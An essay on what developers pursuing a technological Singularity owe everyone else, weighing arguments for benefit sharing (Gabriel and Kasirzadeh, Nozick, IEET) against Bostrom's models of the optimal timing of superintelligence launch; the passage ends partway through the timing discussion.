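# Fast transition or shared benefits: what those pursuing a technological Singularity owe everyone else, and what open development requires

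## The question and the terms it needs

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence beyond the human level changes the world faster than people can foresee or follow. Several large companies now work openly towards the kind of AI that would bring it about. People who want the Singularity disagree about what they owe everyone else. Some want to reach it as early as they can, because disease and old age kill people every day. Others think those pursuing it should put as much effort into sharing the results as into producing them, because the project changes the future of people who never joined it.

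The disagreement is easiest to see in how a developer (the company, state body or network that builds an AI system and decides on its release) assigns staff time and computing power. Suppose it has a year of both, and its engineers can't work on two jobs at once. It could put the year into research and training and have its system in use some months sooner. Or it could spend the year on the people the system would otherwise reach last, by making the system run on cheap phones, testing it in languages with little text online, and working with health ministries in poor countries so that clinics can act on its recommendations.

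In *Abundant Intelligence*, Sam Altman (2025), the head of OpenAI, describes a choice of this sort. He supposes that ten gigawatts of computing power might let AI find a cure for cancer or tutor every student on earth, and that a company short of power would have to choose between them. He proposes building enough to avoid the choice. Cutting the cost of running models serves both ends, because it makes access cheaper and frees computing power for research. According to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), one of the company's models helped optimise the software that runs its models for customers, which cut serving costs by 20 per cent, and the company had just lowered the price of a smaller model by 80 per cent. Such savings do much less for the two billion people who have no Internet access, a figure cited in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh,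 2026).

OpenAI's current plan still aims for both a fast transition and shared benefits. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) list an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth with widely shared gains, and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. They do not say how much of the company's effort each will get.

### Terms

The word "Singularity" comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) quotes Vinge's claim that once people create intelligence greater than their own, history reaches a place "where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". Altman's 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* uses the word more mildly, for a change that Altman expects to happen "bit by bit", with each wonder soon becoming routine.

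Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Neither term has a precise boundary. Altman calls AGI "a weakly defined term", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom declines to define either one precisely in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), explaining that his argument does not depend on where the line falls. A 2025 statement against building superintelligence comes closer to a test. Its preamble, reproduced in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Loose terms do little harm in a philosophical argument but more in a promise, because a developer who undertakes to share its profits "once AGI arrives" has committed to very little until someone defines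 the test and names the person who will apply it.

Launch is the point at which AGI or superintelligence goes into wide use. This may come later than the point at which it could, since a developer might finish a system and hold it back for months of testing. Bostrom grants that the term is a simplification, because in practice there may be a long run of partial releases with no single launch date. A fast transition is the policy of reaching launch as early as the risks allow. It can include a pause. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

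Inclusive distribution means arrangements under which everyone, in every country, gains materially from the technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use "materially" to rule out the weaker idea that people need only have the *opportunity* to benefit, or that nobody should stand in their way. They also distinguish material gain from a right to help govern the technology and from the control of its risks. Both of these come under global interests, meaning the stake of people outside the project and its home country, including the risk they bear and their say in decisions. A developer could give everyone free access and still have exposed them to a danger they had no chance to refuse.

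The access lag is the time between launch and the day a given group of people receives the benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give the example of obstetric forceps, which the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed in the early 1600s. Forceps promised to save many mothers and babies in difficult births, but the family kept them secret for more than three generations to protect its business. In 1723 a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, publicly demonstrated a similar device of his own, and within a decade forceps had entered standard practice. For women giving birth outside the Chamberlens' practice, the lag was more than a century. By contrast, when Nils Bohlin designed the three-point seat belt at Volvo in 1959, the company let other manufacturers use the patent without paying royalties, and adoption spread quickly.

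The day a benefit reaches someone is therefore the launch date plus that person's access lag. An earlier launch brings that day forward for everybody, including the poor, as long as the lag stays the same. Using the developer's year to help poor countries gets the benefit to them sooner only if the work shortens their lag by more than it delays the launch. Even then, people in rich countries, whose lag may be close to zero, get the benefit later. Anyone who would use the year to launch sooner has to account for the risk that a rushed launch, which nobody has prepared for, will lengthen the lag for the people who wait longest.

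### Levels of release

How a developer releases a model determines what other people can do with it. With a closed model, users send requests to the developer's own service. They cannot examine the model, run it on their own machines, or keep a copy in case the developer raises the price or withdraws from their country. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the numbers that training produces) and run or retrain the model on their own hardware, within the terms of a licence. They can also train the safeguards away, and the developer cannot recall the copies. But they cannot see the training data or rebuild the model from scratch. A fully open model comes with its training data and training code, so a user with enough computing power can check how the developer made it and make another. Companies often call a model "open source" when they have published only the weights.

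### Speed, delay and openness

The argument for speed starts from the number of people who die each day. In 2000 Yudkowsky, then a young advocate of the Singularity, put it at 150,000 and wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible, partly because any delay would leave people now living to die of old age. Bostrom puts the current figure at 170,000 and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation but would also be in danger without it. He concludes from a model of the timing that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if one counts only the interests of people who already exist.

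Yudkowsky described "Globalism" as one of the movement's defining principles, which excluded anyone who sought a Singularity for its makers alone. He also thought a private Singularity unlikely, because technology that powerful would affect all humans in the same way. If the benefits do spread by themselves, no developer needs to set aside a year for spreading them, but the case of the forceps suggests that they sometimes don't. Yudkowsky has since changed his mind about speed. In a 2025 book with Nate Soares, which Bostrom disputes, he argues for a global ban on advanced AI.

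Others would put off superintelligence until the world is ready for it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its grim 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, now proposes delaying it until 2040 under a verified agreement between the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look*. The summary in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a cautious decade in which people work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and, as part of the plan's purpose, spread the technology's power widely. The project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." Weaker AI would keep changing the economy in the meantime, and in this scenario only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

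The AI Futures Project sets a date, whereas the 2025 statement sets conditions. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. thezvi reports that the organisers' own polling found 64 per cent in agreement and 5 per cent in favour of the status quo. The demand for public consent may be made on behalf of global interests, but the signatories do not specify which public has to agree, and a majority in one country would leave most of the people at risk without a vote.

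Another group sees openness as the way to share AI's benefits. Mark Zuckerberg makes a version of this case in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026). He sees danger in the concentration of superintelligence. He argues that a person who alone had a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but that the courts would work better than they do today if everyone had one. His remedy is to give everyone superintelligence, and Meta says it will soon resume releasing some open models. Some advocates of openness go further. Ben Goertzel, for example, wants AI to run on decentralised networks that no single company controls.

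Zuckerberg's plan is less open and less global than its title suggests. Much of it consists of free or cheap services that Meta would run, and a free service can still use a closed model. Zuckerberg also wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips because they slow foreign laboratories, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety comes from everyone having the technology. He might reply that people abroad can use American models, but their access would then depend on decisions made in another country.

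### The Technoprogressive Declaration

The remaining position is that progress must be inclusive to be legitimate, so a project that makes no provision for sharing has a poor claim to support, however fast it moves. The transhumanist movement, whose members want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, produced an early statement of this view, the Technoprogressive Declaration, at a conference in Paris in November 2014. The sociologist James Hughes, of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), drafted it there with Amon Twyman of the Institute for Social Futurism, David Wood of the London Futurists and members of the French Transhumanist Association. Twyman (2014), in *Transvision 2014, the Technoprogressive Declaration, & the ISF*, describes the outlook behind the text as opposing "all forms of authoritarianism and inequality of opportunity".

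*Technoprogressive Declaration* (Hughes, 2014) opens by calling the world "unacceptably unequal and dangerous". Its core commitment is that human emancipation requires both technological progress and democracy. Its plainest demand is for governments to dramatically expand research into anti-ageing therapies and for everyone to have access to those therapies "as they are developed", which amounts to asking for almost no access lag. It also calls for a guaranteed income, healthcare and lifelong education for every human being, and for joint work with the movements that try to reduce existential risks.

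The drafters wanted regulators to approve drugs and devices faster, and they expected the state to pay for both research and access, so none of this was a request to slow down. They did not say which should come first when there isn't enough money or staff for both. The developer with one year to assign has to make that choice.

The institute has kept the principle and shifted its focus to ownership. Under its standing definition, in IEET's *Technoprogressive Ideology*, innovations can empower and emancipate people when democratic regulation makes them safe and effective and everyone has equitable access to them. Ten years after Paris, IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism* called for experiments with owning the most powerful AI models publicly or running them as public utilities. It argued that large language models rest on the collective labour of billions of people, who deserve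 a say in how the models work and a dividend from the profits. The same essay lists AGI among the great projects that governments should pursue, so the institute does not favour delay. In a talk that IEET (2026) announced in its May newsletter, Hughes added "universal basic compute", roughly a guaranteed allowance of computing power for each person.

In *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance*, Wood (writing as dw2, 2026) asks that major decisions about technology identify which groups bear the risks and treat none of them as expendable. His standard for access is more lenient than the one in the text he helped write in 2014. He says new capabilities should not stay restricted to small privileged groups "indefinitely" when wider access is technically and economically achievable, and that people who contribute capital or ingenuity may deserve special rewards. A developer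 could meet that standard while delaying wider access for several years.

### What a project owes, and how it could deliver it

All of these positions involve a moral question and a practical one. The moral question is what a project that may bring about a Singularity owes to people outside it. The practical question is which form of development, closed or open, private or public, fast or slow, can deliver what the project owes. People often answer one question as though that settled the other.

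OpenAI, Meta and the IEET all say that everyone should benefit from advanced AI, but they propose different ways to achieve this. OpenAI would do it mainly by making its own service cheap and abundant, Meta by distributing personal AI widely and publishing some models, and the IEET by bringing the most powerful models under public control. Kokotajlo also wants the technology's power spread widely, but he told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", which are what an open-weight release makes public.

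Gabriel and Kasirzadeh deliberately keep the questions apart. They offer five moral arguments that everyone is entitled to a material benefit and leave the means of providing it to empirical study, though they note that advanced AI will probably need several at once: open publication and release of models, services free at the point of use, provision by states, and coordinated global action. Someone can also favour open models without accepting any duty to share, for instance because outsiders find security flaws faster in software they can inspect. And a developer who accepts the duty may still find that publishing the weights does little for people without the hardware to run them.

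## Deciding whether everyone is owed a share

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin with the obstetric forceps, which the Chamberlen family hid, and the seat belt, which Volvo let its competitors copy. The Chamberlens tried several times to sell their secret, which complicates the contrast between greed and generosity. Gooch, in *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery*, describes a petition to the House of Commons found behind a trapdoor in the family's old house in Essex. Its author lamented the deaths that ignorant midwives caused and hinted that he would disclose a safer method for money. In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris to sell the forceps to the French government. The obstetrician François Mauriceau tested him on a woman with a severely deformed pelvis, and both she and the baby died, according to Hektoen International (2025). In the 1680s the family tried and failed to get a patent, according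 to an account from the University of Houston. Hugh eventually found a buyer in Holland, though Hektoen International reports that he handed over only one of the two blades.

Later writers judged the Chamberlens harshly. Phillips, in *Men-Midwives of the past*, wrote that they would "never be forgiven for holding up, for their personal gain," knowledge that suffering women needed, and History Today (2025) attributes many deaths to the secrecy. Still, sharing would have cost the family much more than it cost Volvo. The Chamberlens had no patent to license and their income depended on the secret, while Volvo held a patent and earned its money from cars, so it could give the belt design away and stay in business.

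Part of the delay in access to the forceps continued after the secret was disclosed. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry *Forceps, obstetrical, Chamberlen, steel, 1680-1750* dates common knowledge of the forceps to the 1730s but adds that extensive use took longer.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use such cases to argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technology. They published the paper in July 2026 as employees of Google DeepMind, one of the companies the claim would bind, with a disclaimer that the views are their own. Their conclusion would require a lot of their employer but leave it free to choose how to comply.

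They give five arguments, each meant to support the conclusion on its own. Published replies are hard to find after five months. The sharpest opposition comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known philosophical defence of libertarianism.

### Human rights, and who has to honour them

Article 27 of the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". It also protects the "moral and material interests" of people who produce scientific work, which gives them a right to some return. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, made the right to benefit from science binding on the countries that ratify it. The United States, home of OpenAI, Meta and Google, has not ratified it, as Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) note in *Public Policy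 and Superintelligent AI*.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also argue that people's rights to such things as health, education and physical security give them a claim to certain technologies, because in the modern world nobody can secure these rights for everyone without those technologies. The claim can grow over time. A right to medical care could not have included antibiotics in 1800. If AI makes a higher standard of health and schooling feasible, people may become entitled to it.

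This is the most urgent of the five arguments and also the most limited. It applies only to technologies that matter for basic rights, and only to people whose rights are unmet. Once someone has decent healthcare, schooling and safety, the argument gives them no further claim on an AI company's gains. A developer could object that AI is often the wrong remedy, since a clinic with no staff or electricity needs money first. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that other remedies may be better in theory, but reply that technology can sometimes get around the institutions that block other kinds of help. That is plausible for a nurse who gets advice by phone, but a correct diagnosis doesn't help a patient if the country can't buy the drug they need.

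Philosophers disagree about who has to meet such claims. On the institutionalist view, each state must meet the claims of the people who live within its borders. The duty passes to others only when the state can't or won't perform it, and may then fall on wealthier countries or anyone else with the capacity. On the interactionist view, everyone has the duty from the outset, including companies and individuals, though they have some latitude in how they carry it out. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't need to choose between these views, because under both, the duty can fall on developers where governments are failing their people. They count investors, managers and policymakers as "technologists" along with engineers, so a funder can't leave the duty to the company.

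It is harder to settle how much a developer must do when others do nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that it should do its fair share and may then have to do some of what others have left undone. A company that did so would be making up for governments' neglect, and a government that saw this might do even less. How the helpers divide the costs hardly matters to the person whose rights are at stake, which is a reason to help first and settle the division later. But that doesn't determine how far beyond its fair share a company must go.

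### Great benefits at small cost

The argument from beneficence is that the benefits should be shared because sharing them would do good. Its most demanding form relies on act consequentialism, the theory that everyone must always do whatever produces the best overall result. On this theory, a developer who let a few people capture the gains would act wrongly if sharing them more widely would do more good. Many philosophers reject the theory because it requires too much of people and allows gains to some to justify losses to others.

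Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore rely on a weaker principle, that people who can achieve something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. Under this principle, the claim covers any benefit a technology can bring, whether or not it bears on a human right. The claim has no upper limit, and it doesn't depend on anyone being in desperate need, although need strengthens it.

An obvious objection is that building advanced AI takes a great deal of money and of people's working lives, so sharing the results is not a minor sacrifice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that a sacrifice should be measured against the good it achieves, and that most of what a developer gives up is small compared with benefits for the whole world. But if the possible gain is vast, nearly any sacrifice is small in proportion, and their modest principle becomes almost as demanding as the act consequentialism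 they had set aside. They acknowledge that some philosophers also count the absolute size of the sacrifice, and that the question needs more work.

A better answer for the period after launch is that sharing could be cheap, even in absolute terms. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that spending 0.1 per cent of its GDP on foreign aid would give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. In an extreme case, it might hardly matter whether such a state gave 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent, as long as it gave something.

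Such wealth may be slow to reach a public budget, however. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2026) assumes that some of the gains should be shared and models when the United States, a rich country, could afford to share them with its own residents. Payments worth 11 per cent of GDP would require AI to be roughly five to seven times as productive as it is today on the tasks it can automate, if the public captures about 15 per cent of the income that AI generates for its owners. If the public captured a third, about 3.2 times would be enough.

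Sharing is therefore a greater sacrifice before launch, when a developer needs all its money and staff. After a successful launch, giving away the same amount could be trivial. So the principle supports a binding promise to share future income more strongly than it supports taking engineers off research now, unless the work they would do for poorer countries can't wait.

Bostrom and colleagues add a self-interested reason to make such promises early. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, or when, and an extra million dollars does much less for a billionaire than for a poor person. Most parties would therefore do well to insure themselves by agreeing in advance that the winner will share. This incentive weakens as the likely winners become apparent. A company sure of its lead has little use for the insurance, and most countries were never competing to build superintelligence.

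### The luck of being born somewhere

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite this figure to support the common intuition that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. If so, fortunate people have a responsibility to make things fairer. Access to technologies like electricity and the Internet has shaped the prospects of whole countries, so those who control the next such technology are unusually well placed to reduce this unfairness.

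The claim covers everyone whose prospects suffer from unchosen bad luck, including people who are not poor by any absolute standard. It gets stronger as the world becomes more unequal, and it still holds after basic needs are met. It also has the advantage of not depending on any theory of how global inequality arose.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh address why fairness should require a share in technology when cash might do more. They answer that technology affects which opportunities people have later, and that the large transfers which might equalise people's chances are not happening. Their answer still allows for cash, since fairness would favour sending a village a developer's profits if those could do more for it than the developer's software.

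A libertarian would attack the argument earlier, at the step from "this is unfair" to "somebody must fix it". Nozick imagines ten Robinson Crusoes who work alone for two years on separate islands, then discover each other by radio and learn that some have far more than others. The one with least might say that his island was naturally the poorest and that he did nothing to deserve that. Nozick thinks it clear that each Crusoe is entitled to what he has and that the poorest has no claim of justice on the rest.

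Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that supporters of the argument may have to maintain their position here, and they point to the weight people ordinarily give fairness. That won't persuade anyone who shares Nozick's reaction to the islands. But the islands are a poor model of the AI industry, because its developers did not work alone.

### The debt to other people's work

AI developers draw on centuries of mathematics, on public universities and power grids, and on text that millions of people wrote. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call all of this a "global tree of knowledge" and argue that it creates two obligations. One arises because generations have kept up science for the common good, so people who benefit from it should contribute in return. Usually this means publishing results. When a technology could do serious harm, however, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that a developer may restrict what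 it publishes and contribute useful products or services instead. The duty to share therefore does not always require releasing a model's weights.

The other debt is to people now alive who contribute to the work without a fair return. They include miners of rare earth minerals, teachers, transport workers and the taxpayers who fund all of this. The principle is that everyone who contributes to an effort should get something back from it. Neither debt depends on poverty, so both remain once basic needs are met, but the amount a person may claim can vary with their contribution.

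Nozick has a well-known answer to arguments of this type. Suppose your neighbours find a public address system and start a programme of entertainment, with each of the 365 adults assigned a day to run it. You have occasionally opened your window to listen and enjoyed what you heard. When your turn comes after 138 days, Nozick thinks you have no obligation to give up your day, because people can't put you under an obligation by giving you things you never asked for. He applies the same reasoning to the institutions and language that everyone inherits, which he says do not create "a general floating debt which the current society can collect".

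The reply in the 2026 paper is that developers, unlike passive listeners, collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and build a commercial product out of it. The difference is real, but it doesn't fully refute Nozick's argument. His listener opens the window on purpose, and in a related example someone switches on a radio to hear philosophy readings. If deliberate use alone created a debt, those people would owe something too. Developers differ because they profit, and by far more than a fair contribution would cost.

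Nozick is also arguing mainly about whether your neighbours may force you to take your turn. He leaves room for moral obligations that nobody may enforce. The conclusion that nobody may compel a project to give something back is therefore little help to a director who is voluntarily deciding what it should give.

Contributors who have already been paid may not be owed a further share. In Nozick's picture of a free market, the miner and the engineer each agreed to a wage, and if markets work reasonably well, each receives roughly what their work added. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that it is far from clear whether people across the whole supply chain have been fairly rewarded. The argument also doesn't cover the many people whose writing was used as training data without any contract.

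The argument is weakest in showing that everyone is owed a share, since it is hard to see what a newborn on a remote island has contributed to machine learning. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that, because no one can trace individual contributions, the practical course is to make sure everybody benefits. They add that the claim would extend to everyone if humanity owned the earth's natural resources in common, as Thomas Paine believed. Making sure everybody benefits is a sensible practical solution, but it's a rule of thumb for paying contributors and would allow much larger payments to people who plainly contributed more.

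### The rules of the world economy

Many political philosophers think that principles of justice apply to a society's main institutions because those institutions organize cooperation, use force and shape people's lives without their consent. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh find the same features in the world economy. It runs on large-scale exchange, its rules are enforced by international bodies and sanctions, and it affects people who never had the option of leaving it. If such a system must meet a standard of justice, the present one falls well short, with 650 million people hungry and 150 million children stunted. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also point to trade rules that shelter rich countries' industries and to the practice of letting whoever rules a country sell its natural resources.

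AI developers take part in this economy and profit from it, so they share responsibility for making it fairer. Spreading the benefits of technology is one way to meet that responsibility. How much they owe depends on the standard used. Some philosophers would apply domestic principles of equality to the whole world, which would require sharing well beyond basic needs. Others accept only a global minimum, so the obligation would end once everyone reached it.

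A nationalist would dispute the premise. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that full duties of economic justice hold only among people who live under the same state, because it coerces them in their own name. A cruder version of the nationalist view is that a country's taxpayers paid for the laboratories and power lines, so the benefits belong to them. Their contribution may well entitle them to a larger share, but not to everything, because so many of the inputs came from abroad. Nozick, who opposed global redistribution, argued that people who believe a group jointly owns its territory or minerals must explain why those living there have rights over them that outsiders lack. A government that claims to own AI on behalf of its citizens needs a similar explanation.

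Even if a nationalist argument succeeded in reducing what foreigners can claim as a matter of economic justice, there would still be a duty to meet basic rights where other states have failed, and to do great good when it takes little sacrifice.

### The inventor's right to a return

These arguments allow developers to profit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that effort, investment and large contributions can justify larger rewards, and that inventors need incentives to continue research. They reject only a right to *exclusive* benefit. They also ask libertarians how, even if people own themselves, inventing something can put everyone else under a duty to leave it alone.

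Nozick, adapting John Locke, answers that people may acquire unowned things as long as this doesn't make others worse off by taking away something they were free to use. His example is a medical researcher who synthesises a new drug from common chemicals and sells it only on his own terms. The chemicals are still available to everyone and nobody had the drug before, so in Nozick's view nobody has lost anything. The Chamberlens would pass this test, as would an AI developer that trained its model on text everyone else can still read. Workers who lose their jobs to the model would have no complaint under this rule either, because Nozick excludes harm from competition.

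But Nozick doesn't think the inventor's right lasts for ever. A patent stops other people from using what they might have invented for themselves, so he suggests that it should expire after roughly the time independent discovery would have taken. Jan Palfijn came up with his own forceps about a century after the Chamberlens. When several companies are pursuing the same kind of AI system, a rival might develop one independently within months, so the first developer's exclusive right would be much shorter. The limit applies only to the right to stop others from copying, and doesn't entitle anyone to the developer's help.

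### A claim that comes from exposure to risk

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention imposed risk as a further reason to share the benefits but don't develop the point. Bostrom and colleagues had developed it earlier, using the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If creating superintelligence could destroy humanity, she shares that risk with everyone else. Fairness then requires that she receive "some commensurate portion of the benefits" if things turn out well.

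*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. Even assuming that companies and governments adopt cost-effective precautions, the experts gave each risk more than a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, and five of the risks more than 10 per cent. These were not estimates of human extinction, and the researchers concede that bias may have inflated some answers. For most of the risks, the experts assigned primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

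The girl's claim grows with the danger. Let *p* be the chance that the project kills her, *L* the value to her of everything she would then lose, and *B* the benefit she receives if all goes well. She breaks even on average when (1 − *p*)*B* = *pL*, so *B* = *pL*/(1 − *p*). At a risk of 1 per cent, the benefit has to be worth about a hundredth of everything she stands to lose. At 10 per cent it has to be worth a ninth, and at 50 per cent the whole. No one can compensate her after the catastrophe, so she has to receive the full amount beforehand or in the cases where she survives.

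This argument appeals to people who are unmoved by the other five, because it starts from something the developer does to others. Nozick himself allows that, since nobody can make up for a death afterwards, the next best course might be to "compensate all those upon whom its risk is imposed". He worries that such a scheme would be too cumbersome to run. With superintelligence, part of that problem goes away, because the risk falls on everyone and the developer needn't work out who was exposed.

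People who were put at risk still have a claim after their basic needs are met, because the claim depends on the danger they were exposed to and what they could lose. This argument also comes closest to supporting equal shares, at least if everyone faces the same danger and has as much to lose.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a practical objection to their own principle: charging innovators for every risk, without crediting them for the good they do to strangers, could discourage worthwhile experiments. The natural remedy is to count AI's general benefits towards what developers owe. If the girl gets a cheap cure for a disease that would have killed her, the developer has repaid some of its debt to her, whether or not it meant to help her, but it has repaid nothing if the cure never reaches her village.

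Compensating people for a risk also doesn't mean they consented to it. Nozick argues that people who live near a factory may forbid an unusually dangerous process without paying the owner for lost profits. People who would rather forbid a dangerous AI project than be compensated for it have a similar case, and promising them future benefits doesn't answer it.

### How much the claim settles

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that in nearly all cases resembling today's world, "something significant is owed to all". They call the case *pro tanto*, meaning that the claim counts unless weightier reasons oppose it. They don't give a percentage; the amount depends on factors such as how much the technology can do, how badly off people are, who contributed and whether governments are playing their part.

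The claim doesn't specify how benefits must be shared, so a developer might meet it partly by sharing income. For instance, it could adopt a windfall clause, which commits it in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Ordinary sales can be enough when the price doesn't keep people out, though Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that markets alone will be enough for technology as powerful as advanced AI. A closed model could satisfy the claim if its benefits reached everyone.

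The claim that everyone is owed a share concerns what people end up with, so it does not require a project to put equal effort into sharing and building. A developer might do all it should with a few per cent of its budget if the system is cheap to spread, but half the budget might not be enough if clinics lack staff and villages lack power. Whether everyone is also owed a say in governing the technology is a separate question.

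A supporter of a fast transition can accept all of this and promise everyone a share soon after launch, since the claim as stated has no deadline. Whether that is good enough depends on how long people then have to wait. Those with the strongest claims under the human-rights argument are also among the least likely to survive a long wait, whether before or after launch.

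## Working out what delay costs and who bears the risk

Anyone who dies before launch gets none of the benefits, however fairly a developer plans to share them. Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing is a detailed attempt to weigh those deaths against the chance that a launch kills everybody. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year of delay means about 62 million more deaths, provided that an earlier launch would have saved all of those people.

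He deliberately narrows the question to how outcomes affect people who already exist, which is called a person-affecting view, so the generations who would never be born after an extinction don't count. He also leaves aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

### The surgery analogy and the 97 per cent threshold

Opponents of AGI sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison is wrong because someone who refuses to play roulette goes home safe, whereas everyone now alive is going to die anyway, most of them within a few decades. So he prefers the comparison with a heart patient considering a risky operation.

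His first model allows only two choices, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that superintelligence would bring rejuvenation treatments that hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the risk for a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. Someone with a constant yearly risk *m* lives 1/*m* more years on average, or about 1,400 years in this case.

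Let *x* be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. A launch then gives the average person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, compared with 40 if nobody ever launches. Launching gives more expected years when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The general version also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is better when

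*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

If life after launch were twice as good as it is now, the threshold would rise to 98.6 per cent.

The exact lifespan hardly matters as long as it is very long. Bostrom told readers of LessWrong, an online forum popular in AI safety, that he had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily as an illustration. Whether superintelligence can stop ageing matters much more. If it only raised the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

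Even 33 per cent is higher than many experts' estimates of the danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a mean estimate of 14.4 per cent for extinction within a hundred years, although answers ranged from effectively zero to near certainty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that many experts put the risk at around 10 per cent, yet it recommends postponing superintelligence, possibly for decades. These estimates don't refer to a single launch, so the comparison is rough. But someone who accepts them and still wants to wait needs another reason, such as the hope that waiting will make the launch safer.

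### What a year of waiting buys

Delaying a launch can be like putting off surgery until a better surgeon is available. In Bostrom's second model, safety research reduces the risk of a launch by a fixed proportion each year, while people continue to die at a rate of 2.5 per cent a year.

Suppose the risk of dying from a launch is 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of that risk every year. Waiting one year lowers it to 18 per cent, a gain of two percentage points. Over the same year, the average person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying of something else. Because they had only a four-in-five chance of surviving a launch anyway, this lowers their overall chance of survival by about two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, and the model's recommended wait is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the first year of waiting gains five points and loses little more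 than one, and the recommended wait rises to 9.4 years.

His formula for the best launch date implies that waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*)

and *g* is the proportion of the risk that research removes each year. When *g* is 50 per cent, the model waits until the risk is down to about 3 per cent. When *g* is 10 per cent, it launches at 19 per cent, and when *g* is 1 per cent, at 69 per cent. It may seem perverse to accept more danger because safety research is going badly. But in this model a wait that brings little extra safety mostly means that more people die before launch. The longest waits occur when the risk starts very high and research is slow but still useful.

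The model so far treats a year of life in the distant future as equal to a year now. Bostrom tries three changes, adding each to the ones before. The first is to discount future years by 3 per cent annually. Life centuries from now then counts for little, while the danger of dying soon counts almost as much as before, so the best launch date moves later. The second is to make life after launch twice as good, which moves the date earlier again. If the difference in quality is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to launch sooner, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the better life. The third is to add risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them, which suggests they value each additional year less than the one before.

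These are the recommended waits when research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year:

| Version of the model | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years |
| And risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Risk aversion makes only a modest difference, partly because he assumes a mild form of it. He sets its strength at 0.26, a typical value from health economics, so in the standard formula the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74. Someone with those preferences would turn down the coin flip for double their remaining years but accept it for about two and a half times as many. In the first model, the same preferences would lower the 97 per cent threshold only to 93 per cent. Plenty of people would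 refuse both gambles, and it isn't clear that a figure from health economics applies to a choice between living for centuries and everyone dying.

### Reaching AGI quickly and then pausing

Safety research will probably advance unevenly. Until AGI exists, researchers must study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that stage, followed by diminishing returns. In his illustrative figures, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first three or four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. On these figures, a month of waiting reduces the risk most just after AGI becomes possible.

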